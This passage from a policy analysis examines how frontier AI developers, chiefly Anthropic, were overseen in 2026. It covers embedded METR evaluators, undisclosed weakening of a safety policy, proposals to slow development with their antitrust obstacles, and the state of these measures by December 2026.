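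Six evaluators can't check everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of examiners. Zvi thinks the companies haven't fully delivered the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR has no power to stop a model, and no law requires Anthropic to keep the evaluators.

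### How two of these measures would have changed February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a test case for the duty to list changes and the ban on lowering commitments without approval.

Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, 56 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Anthropic didn't mention 27 of the 86 in its published account.

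If Anthropic had been required to list its changes, readers would have learned about all 86 on the day of publication. For example, it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards, and had moved its plans for security audits to a separate compliance document. The requirement would have made no difference to the most important change, dropping the pause, because Anthropic had openly explained its reasons for that.

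A ban on lowering commitments without a regulator's approval would have directly affected Anthropic's commitment to pause. If Anthropic had applied on 24 February and the regulator had ninety days to decide, the old policy would have stayed in force until 25 May. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, so it would have had to judge that model by the old thresholds and, if the model had crossed one, provide the old safeguards or pause.

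The regulator might well have approved most of the changes. Anthropic had good reasons to replace tests that gave unclear results. On the pause, the regulator could have asked for evidence that rivals were about to overtake Anthropic with weaker safeguards. The company said none had yet done so. If the regulator had refused, Anthropic could still have tried to use the competitor clause in its old policy.

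Neither measure would have worked if it had covered only the document a developer writes to comply with SB 53, because Anthropic made its promise to pause in a separate voluntary policy. A legislature would have to cover every published safety commitment, which would give companies a strong reason to publish fewer. If the bar had existed in 2023, Anthropic might never have promised to pause.

### Slowing development instead

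Slowing development would also narrow the gap, as measured by the number of models released before the law catches up. Anthropic has averaged 86 days between flagship models. At that pace, a developer would release nine or ten in the 835 days between Anthropic's first policy and SB 53. At half that pace, it would release about five.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei's September essay set out a three-step plan for slowing AI development. Companies would first let evaluators work inside them. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. He did not propose to stop training models.

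Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he acknowledged that "passing laws can take time" and argued that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

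The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### The antitrust problem

If competing AI companies agree to slow down, a court may treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

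Sharing information about threats carries much less antitrust risk. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The bill, as described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, covers information sharing, so it probably wouldn't make a joint slowdown legal. AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid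 'Moat-Digging'*.

Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests because they could protect the companies from new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share that concern. Leading developers could save billions on training while still selling their existing models. If they also helped write the common standards, they could choose ones that newcomers would struggle to meet.

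The objection is weaker if only the leaders have to slow down, because smaller rivals would have time to catch up. And if Congress required a waiting period, companies could obey it without making any agreement with each other. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a waiting period set by law, with rules that would apply only to frontier companies.

### What had happened by December 2026

| Proposal | Position at the start of December 2026 |
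|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR employees work at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised similar access |
| Common limits on pace | No announced agreement; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed safety |
| Antitrust exemption for sharing threat information | Not yet law |
| Waiting period before a new model helps to build its successors | Anthropic is trying 14 days; Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 |
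| Slower training | Anthropic has moved its next large run from November to January |
| Agreement with China | The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents |

Supporters of the antitrust exemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that they succeeded. But the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill by early November, and lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the final text at the end of the month.

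Anthropic has delayed its training run by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the delay isn't a response to any incident. If so, it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed accidents. Smaller research projects have continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so it slows the company less than a full halt would.

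The 14-day waiting period is much weaker. During it, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. On that assumption, the waits would add at most 84 days. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei thinks researchers need. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because staff could keep working with the previous model.

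Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end the waiting period without breaking a promise. Its commitment to embedded evaluators is firmer, because Amodei did not call it an experiment, but it is still voluntary.
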